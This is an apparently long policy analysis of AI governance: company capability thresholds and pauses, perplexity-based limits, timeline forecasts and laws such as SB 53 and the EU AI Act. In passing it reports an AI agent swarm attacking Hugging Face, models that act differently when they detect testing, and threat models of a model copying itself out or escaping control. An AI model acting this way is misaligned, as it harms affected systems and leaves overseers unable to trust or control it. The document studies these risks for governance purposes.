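Luck played a part, since the companies happened to find weaknesses in the algorithms that everyone was already leaving. If an AI model had instead found a practical attack on lattice-based encryption, the transition would have been moving the world onto vulnerable algorithms. Cryptographers had at least prepared for surprises in general. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, describes cryptography as a field designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence, and Whitehouse said the discovery was unexpected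 but broadly within the scenarios his agency had considered.

That preparation is called crypto-agility, which NIST (2025) defines as the ability to replace algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. An agile program reads its choice of algorithm from a settings file, so an administrator can switch algorithms without waiting for a software update. Vought's memo requires crypto-agility as well as the new algorithms.

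Agility shortens y, the only one of Mosca's three numbers that an organisation can do much about. If replacement in the original example took 2 years instead of 8, the last vulnerable message would stop needing secrecy in year 12, just as the machine arrived, which a better forecast could not have achieved. An organisation that can change its encryption in months is better placed whether the first attack uses a quantum computer or an ordinary one. The forecasts that shaped the 2030 and 2035 deadlines concerned quantum computers and would not have helped against an attack run on ordinary computers.

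Another safeguard is to use two algorithms at once, so that an attacker must break both. The example in Vought's memo combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. If the undisclosed weaknesses affect that curve, the combination depends mainly on ML-KEM, and the lattice papers have made ML-KEM's long-term security slightly less certain. The review panel therefore wants NIST to standardise more algorithms based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

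Switching algorithms cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. An attacker may also be able to trick a system that accepts several algorithms into using the weakest, so administrators must turn the old ones off. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, but older devices with encryption that cannot be changed will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

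## Frontier AI companies: capability thresholds and voluntary slowdowns

Governments set dates for replacing encryption, whereas the leading AI companies rely on if-then commitments, which tie precautions to what a model can do. The dangers include an amateur starting an epidemic with a model's help and an AI system permanently escaping human control. Neither has happened, and experts disagree about how soon either could. They can still agree in advance on what a company should do if a test shows that a model has the abilities either would require.

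### Where the promises came from

The idea took shape in 2023 at the group now called METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first company policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul. At the summit, 16 companies jointly promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below them. The promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

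Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, wrote the best-known explanation of the method for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and make the model hard to steal. Karnofsky hoped the method would appeal to both people who doubted the danger and people who feared it, since a company would pay for the most expensive precautions only if the capability appeared.

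The safeguards, however, take time to build, as dikes do. If a company needs a year to secure its computers and its models go from harmless to dangerous in six months, the test will come too late. Companies therefore try to test early. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had some form of early-warning or scalable evaluation.

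### What counts, and who decides

The three companies' frameworks looked like this in their 2025 versions:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities that count | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating AI research | Help with biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Help with the same weapons as Anthropic's list; cyberattacks; manipulation; automating AI research; undermining human control |
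| Trigger | A threshold for each capability, tied to an AI Safety Level (ASL) | "High" and "Critical" levels | Critical Capability Levels |
| What follows | Tighter security and stronger barriers to misuse | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Tighter security, and a review of the safeguards before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
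| What lets the company relax | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |

The clauses in the bottom row matter most when companies are racing each other. Under its clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, judge that doing so would not add meaningfully to the overall risk, and still protect the public better than the rival did. The argument for such clauses is that holding back protects few people if the same help is already available elsewhere. But they mean that one careless company could give all the others a reason to lower their standards. Mengesha regards Anthropic's clause as a relaxation of its commitments that does nothing to limit the harm.

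### How Anthropic loosened its central promise

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not implement the required safeguards. In February 2026, the company stopped promising to do so regardless of what others did. The third version of its policy separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company would consider a delay mainly if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

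Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Tests had also often left the company unable to say whether a model had passed a threshold, and no single company could provide the strongest security that the old policy implied. These reasons are serious, but they were fairly predictable in 2023. The company gave up the most demanding part of its promise just as its models were getting closer to the point where it would apply. In return for the lost guarantee, it undertook to give outsiders more information by publishing safety goals and regular reports on risk.

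Other revisions have narrowed or widened the set of risks covered. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

### Triggers that companies have acted on

The first well-documented delay came in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei postponed the release for more tests while he was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). If the model had reached ASL-3 before its safeguards were ready, the policy would have required Anthropic to hold it back or deliberately weaken it.

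That May the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training build a weapon. It had not shown that the model could do this. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and limits on how fast data could leave the company's servers. The limits make it harder to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI took a similar precaution in biology two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent.

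A rule of "act unless you can rule it out" reduces the chance of missing a real danger but causes more false alarms. That trade-off was worthwhile here because the model still went on sale and few customers ask about nerve agents. The rule would be much harder to follow if it required a company to stop training.

In April 2026, Anthropic saw a leap in hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview and gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic's policy covered cyberattacks as a risk to study but set no formal threshold for them, so the company's leaders had to decide without one. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

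According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably used up much of a lead of several months. The restriction also gave defenders a head start, which a delay alone would not have done.

### The slowdown of November 2026

Amodei (2026) went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The slowdown was therefore partly a response to a small version of the event he feared.

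On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. No particular incident prompted the decision, and the company could extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

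Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes two further steps. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, and it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained one to research future models. The release pause comes closest to an if-then commitment, because it followed a failed check. Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). No such check triggered the 14-day wait or determines when it ends.

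The value of a delay depends on how the company uses it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow, including people who had led work on capabilities. Anthropic is also building computer systems that better protect its models' weights.

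In September OpenAI had already stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time while it worked on safety and security, which it said came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

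### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and much of that work will benefit the next training run.

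The waiting period would cause a longer delay, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait for each model, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for an industry-wide law, which would postpone the same milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

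Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Each day of waiting adds only two to three days of delay because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants "an extra year or two". If the ratio from the 60-day case held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months after each AI model.

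These estimates are not independent of each other, and Lifland stresses their wide uncertainty. They also measure only time, and a month is more useful if a company uses it to fix its monitoring. Still, given these estimates, the announced steps seem to be at most practice for a slowdown. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and a "first small step". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h when driving in fog near the Grand Canyon.

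The deeper disagreement is over what to limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China, and prefers caps on the computing power companies use for this research. A cap does not require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, but it also restricts harmless work and becomes less restrictive in practice as researchers learn to do more with each chip.

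### A limit measured by perplexity

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going beyond each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sets out in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

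Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, in text that it has not seen before. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p)

This quantity is also called pretraining loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent. At 0.76 the figure is about 47 per cent. Pachocki links OpenAI's measurements to what its models could do:

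| Log-perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects new capabilities but cannot say which |

As the last row shows, perplexity is an attractive measure for a hazard nobody has observed because it tracks general progress, while a capability test can find only the dangers somebody thought to test for. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a better way to monitor what a model is thinking. He has not proposed a number. Any number would be partly arbitrary because, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, nobody had predicted which abilities would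 appear at which loss.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve and three objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with an index that Anthropic uses to combine many capability tests:

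| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances made after pretraining, and the table shows how much it can miss.

Kaplan also thinks a limit would be easy to evade, because a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

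Some of Kaplan's evidence on that third point is ambiguous. Automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. That suggests more pretraining does no harm, but Kaplan notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so the lower score may partly reflect models behaving better because they detect the test.

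He would keep loss as one of several measures, with the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures would be harder to game than loss alone, but companies would have more to argue about when the measures disagree. Neither company has yet proposed a value at which anyone must stop.

### When the test cannot give an answer

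Capability tests have become less precise as models have improved. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. If a company had set a threshold at 24 hours, this estimate could not have shown whether the model had crossed it, because the interval extends far below and far above 24.

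Harder tasks would help for a while, but they take time to write and do not solve the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to act, but by 2026 it was citing the same doubt as a reason to give up its fixed promise to pause.

### Rivals with different thresholds

OpenAI's "High", Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's safety levels do not measure the same things, so when one company's model reaches a threshold, the other companies learn little from it. Mengesha adds that the policies treat each hazard separately and leave out mixed cases, such as a model that can copy itself out of a company's computers but cannot improve itself further. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file their if-then plans for a common set of scenarios. Companies might post bonds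 that they would forfeit if they failed to act on their own triggers.

The registry would address a problem that economists have found in experiments. When players must together pay enough to avert a disaster but do not know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate. A company that does not know what its rivals would do has a similar reason not to slow down.

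Competition with China limits how far American companies think they can slow down. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the American lead is about 6 to 7 months, and that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods. On this account, slower American releases would give Chinese developers less to learn from, so a slowdown would shorten the lead by less than the length of the delay, particularly if companies delayed only the public release. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that better estimates would settle the matter, and reports that nobody asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough.

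### A company that judges its own trigger

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had apparently already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

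Cotra's reading was not binding, because Anthropic decides whether it has passed its own thresholds. Outsiders could not fully check the case either, because the company had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. They have even less evidence about the training delay, since, as TechTrenches points out, nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. But Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

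Amodei accepts much of this criticism. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He wants binding law, with a qualified agency setting the thresholds. OpenAI similarly complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Until there is such a law, both companies are relying on embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but finds that the companies have so far given less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets (thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Unlike bank supervisors, who answer to a regulator that can penalise the bank, the evaluators at Anthropic can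 report that it has passed a threshold but cannot make it stop.

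## Frontier AI and governments: laws, scientific panels and forecasts

Amodei wants binding law, but nobody knows how long legislators have to write it. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

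### What the forecasts rest on

The group relied most on METR's report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the estimated doubling in the company's pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. (If the causes multiply, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74.) Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

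The group then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Assume that models' judgement about what research to pursue keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported estimates of how much AI speeds up staff | Mid-2028 |
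| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but all the methods rely on a few months of data, much of it from one company. The February date is the least convincing because it comes only from the runs that fit the actual outcome, to which the model had assigned less than a 4 per cent chance. The model's structure may therefore be wrong, and selecting the runs that fit does not correct that. The group looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

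In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward one member's median date for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also conceded that their original method had a serious weakness. The method extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, but nobody knows what length would amount to full automation.

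Other forecasts fall in the same few years. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October that artificial general intelligence was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's goal is weaker evidence than a forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks people were right to forecast earlier dates after METR's report, and should have done so months before because of what the companies were already saying. But he worries that some now expect superintelligence in 2027 rather than just considering it possible.

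Sceptics of comparable standing mostly dispute the premises instead of offering a later date. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that even powerful AI would take decades to transform the economy, because organisations change slowly. That argument is strong for hospitals and law firms but weaker for AI research, where the company that builds a model is also its first user.

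A second criticism is about the quality of the literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative models of runaway growth. They want regulators to pay more attention to who controls AI and how society already uses it. But they searched for papers in September 2024 and left out blogs and company reports, so their review does not cover the measurements behind the 2027 forecasts.

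*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes the OECD's scenarios for AI in 2030, which range from a plateau to accelerating progress. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, thinks present evidence cannot rule out any of them. It gives no probabilities, just as the Dutch meteorologists refused to give any for their climate scenarios.

The most useful evidence would show what is causing the acceleration. OpenAI says its pretraining progress sped up steeply in 2026, but it mainly credits long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Progress has also sped up before from a cause other than automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index of capabilities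 began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Reasoning models arrived around that time, when AI could do far less of the research itself.

If a new technique explains most of the recent gain, the pace should level off once companies have exploited it. If AI is doing the research, the pace should keep rising even without a new technique or many more chips. An outside assessment like METR's at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, repeated every few months, would help distinguish between these explanations. It would not settle the argument with Narayanan and Kapoor, which depends on how quickly the rest of the economy changes.

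### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma". They may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

At the first AI safety summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued for waiting to legislate. He thought binding requirements would probably be necessary, but said a government needs to know exactly what it is legislating for and should base its rules on test results (Heren, in *AI should be seen as a 'co-pilot'*). The best argument for his position is that a law fixes the measure its drafters understood when they wrote it. For example, California's 2025 law identifies the most advanced models by the computing power used to train them, and within about a year it began to miss some of them.

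One argument for acting early is that AI companies hold most of the evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof favours the industry when it controls what outsiders can study, as tobacco companies once did. They argued that early rules should aim to produce evidence. Waiting also leaves less time to prepare. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won Britain's 2024 election. More than a year later, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had yet to introduce a bill.

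Part of the dispute is about what counts as evidence. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI bill, SB 1047, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. He then commissioned an expert review, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which drew on historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research. This broader standard matters because a government that accepts only observed harm as evidence cannot act until the harm has occurred.

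Newsom signed the resulting law, SB 53, in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose more about their risks, which can inform later policy. That should appeal to both sides, since a disclosure requirement is a light burden and easy to reverse. Disclosure gains time only if someone must act on what companies disclose, and so far few rules require that.

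### Panels without a trigger

Governments at the 2023 summit also agreed to set up an expert panel inspired by the UN's climate panel, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in charge of its first report (Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). That became the *International AI Safety Report*. There are now several bodies doing related work:

| Body | Task | Recent or scheduled output | Does any rule depend on it? |
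|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Review the science without recommending policies | 2026 edition, published in February | No |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy | A report for the governance talks scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 | No |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Test models and study safeguards | Letter to the prime minister, published on 30 November 2026 | No |

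The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members the following February, over American objections. The panel can reach countries that had little part in the earlier report, but it reports to a discussion forum, whereas the ozone panels report to governments that negotiate binding limits.

National institutes know more about current models because companies let them test some before release. Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a ministry, and its directors wrote the November letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*,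 they also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work for much more capable systems.

The institute has also measured the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete unaided. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length was doubling every eight months, that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, and that later models have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8 times a year, and doubling every five months means growing about 5.3 times. This measure would make a good signpost, but nobody has attached a trigger to it. The institute's findings led the prime minister to make a speech and ask for international talks, but no company had to do anything as a result.

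The American counterpart is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on testing frontier models and giving the government early access to them, but companies take part voluntarily (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*).

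The European Union has come closest to linking expert warnings to a legal duty. Its AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts who can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Commission may then place that model under stricter rules, but it does not have to.

### Rules in force in Europe and California

Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

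Exceeding the 10²⁵ compute threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can still argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or member governments object.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure dozens of people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including AI escaping its developer's control (La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and lets the state seek civil penalties. But each company chooses its own capability thresholds and most of its safeguards, so a company with a lax framework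 can comply by following it.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, taking account of new technology and international standards, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The first report is due in 2027, and the legislature does not have to act on it. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so changes based on that report would ordinarily start in January 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right, a superhuman AI researcher would already exist by then. An annual review suits a hazard that changes over several years, and lawmakers chose it before anyone had measured the recent acceleration.

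A second California law, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a system of independent verification organisations to assess AI models. A state agency will oversee requirements for their expertise, their methods and their independence from the companies they assess (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). This could produce a supply of competent auditors, which would also be useful to other governments, but developers don't have to hire one. Illinois has gone further by passing a bill under which auditors check whether a company follows its own framework.

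### A threshold that missed the frontier

SB 53 was the first American law to identify advanced AI by a minimum amount of computing power, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the flood planners' terms, computing power is the signpost and 10²⁶ operations is the trigger.

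The attraction of computing power is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. For pretraining, a common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters (essentially its weights) on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10²⁶ operations. Capability tests, by contrast, require a model that already exists, and their results are open to dispute.

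The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had exceeded the threshold, and it expected other major developers to follow soon. It also warned that better algorithms might produce more capable models with less computing power. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that this had happened. It said most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*).

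The act still appears to cover Anthropic. A developer qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, one model above the threshold, and later fine-tuning counts towards that threshold. Since "most" of Anthropic's models fell below it, at least one presumably did not. Anthropic also earns far more than $500 million a year, which makes it a "large" developer under the act, so it must keep publishing a framework.

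The gap concerns individual models, because SB 53 requires a report on safety and intended use only when a developer releases a new model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It therefore did not require one for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, although the company publishes similar documents voluntarily. According to IT之家, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The act does not cover a developer that never exceeds the threshold, however capable its models are.

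Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect his company more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently. But the lower threshold would also become outdated as algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year (an invented rate), a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and would fall below the new threshold soon afterwards.

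David Sacks, who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, objects that 10²⁵ is too low. He warned that an Anthropic-written federal bill using that figure would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). His concern would be justified if computing power were the only test, but the June framework on which the bill builds would cover only developers that also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)), and few start-ups have either.

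Laws could also use spending instead of computing power to decide which developers to cover. A Michigan bill would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model (Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*). A test of total spending is harder to escape through efficient training, because it includes research and failed experiments. But spending is a weak guide to what a model can do. McCandlish wants regulators to also consider capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research. European officials can already do some of this, because they can look beyond the computing threshold when it misclassifies a model. California's officials can only recommend that the legislature change the state's threshold.

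### Proposals for coordination

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

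1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham relied on his institute's projections, but he was also responding to a cyberattack that had just disrupted Britain's work and pensions ministry. He said the attackers had probably used AI. He told the committee that AI had become a prominent political issue unbelievably fast since he took office in July. As with the first Dutch long-term plan, a recent disaster made a projection more persuasive, though the cyberattack was small compared with what the institute fears.

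The compact has no numerical limits so far, and leaders would not sign it until a summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the summit. The institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami, and these standards could make the first three aims specific enough to check.

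The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His administration has nevertheless obtained a voluntary agreement, the White House Accords, in which AI companies promised to set safety standards and best practices. Altman has suggested that perplexity could help them do so, according to thezvi.

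Congress has competing drafts of a frontier AI law but has not passed one. Two House members published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. It would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, who would judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, a tougher test than whether it had followed its own framework. In return, the draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill yet but doubted that it would pass. Anthropic's own draft would also override some state rules. Either draft could replace parts of SB 53 before California has time to learn from it.

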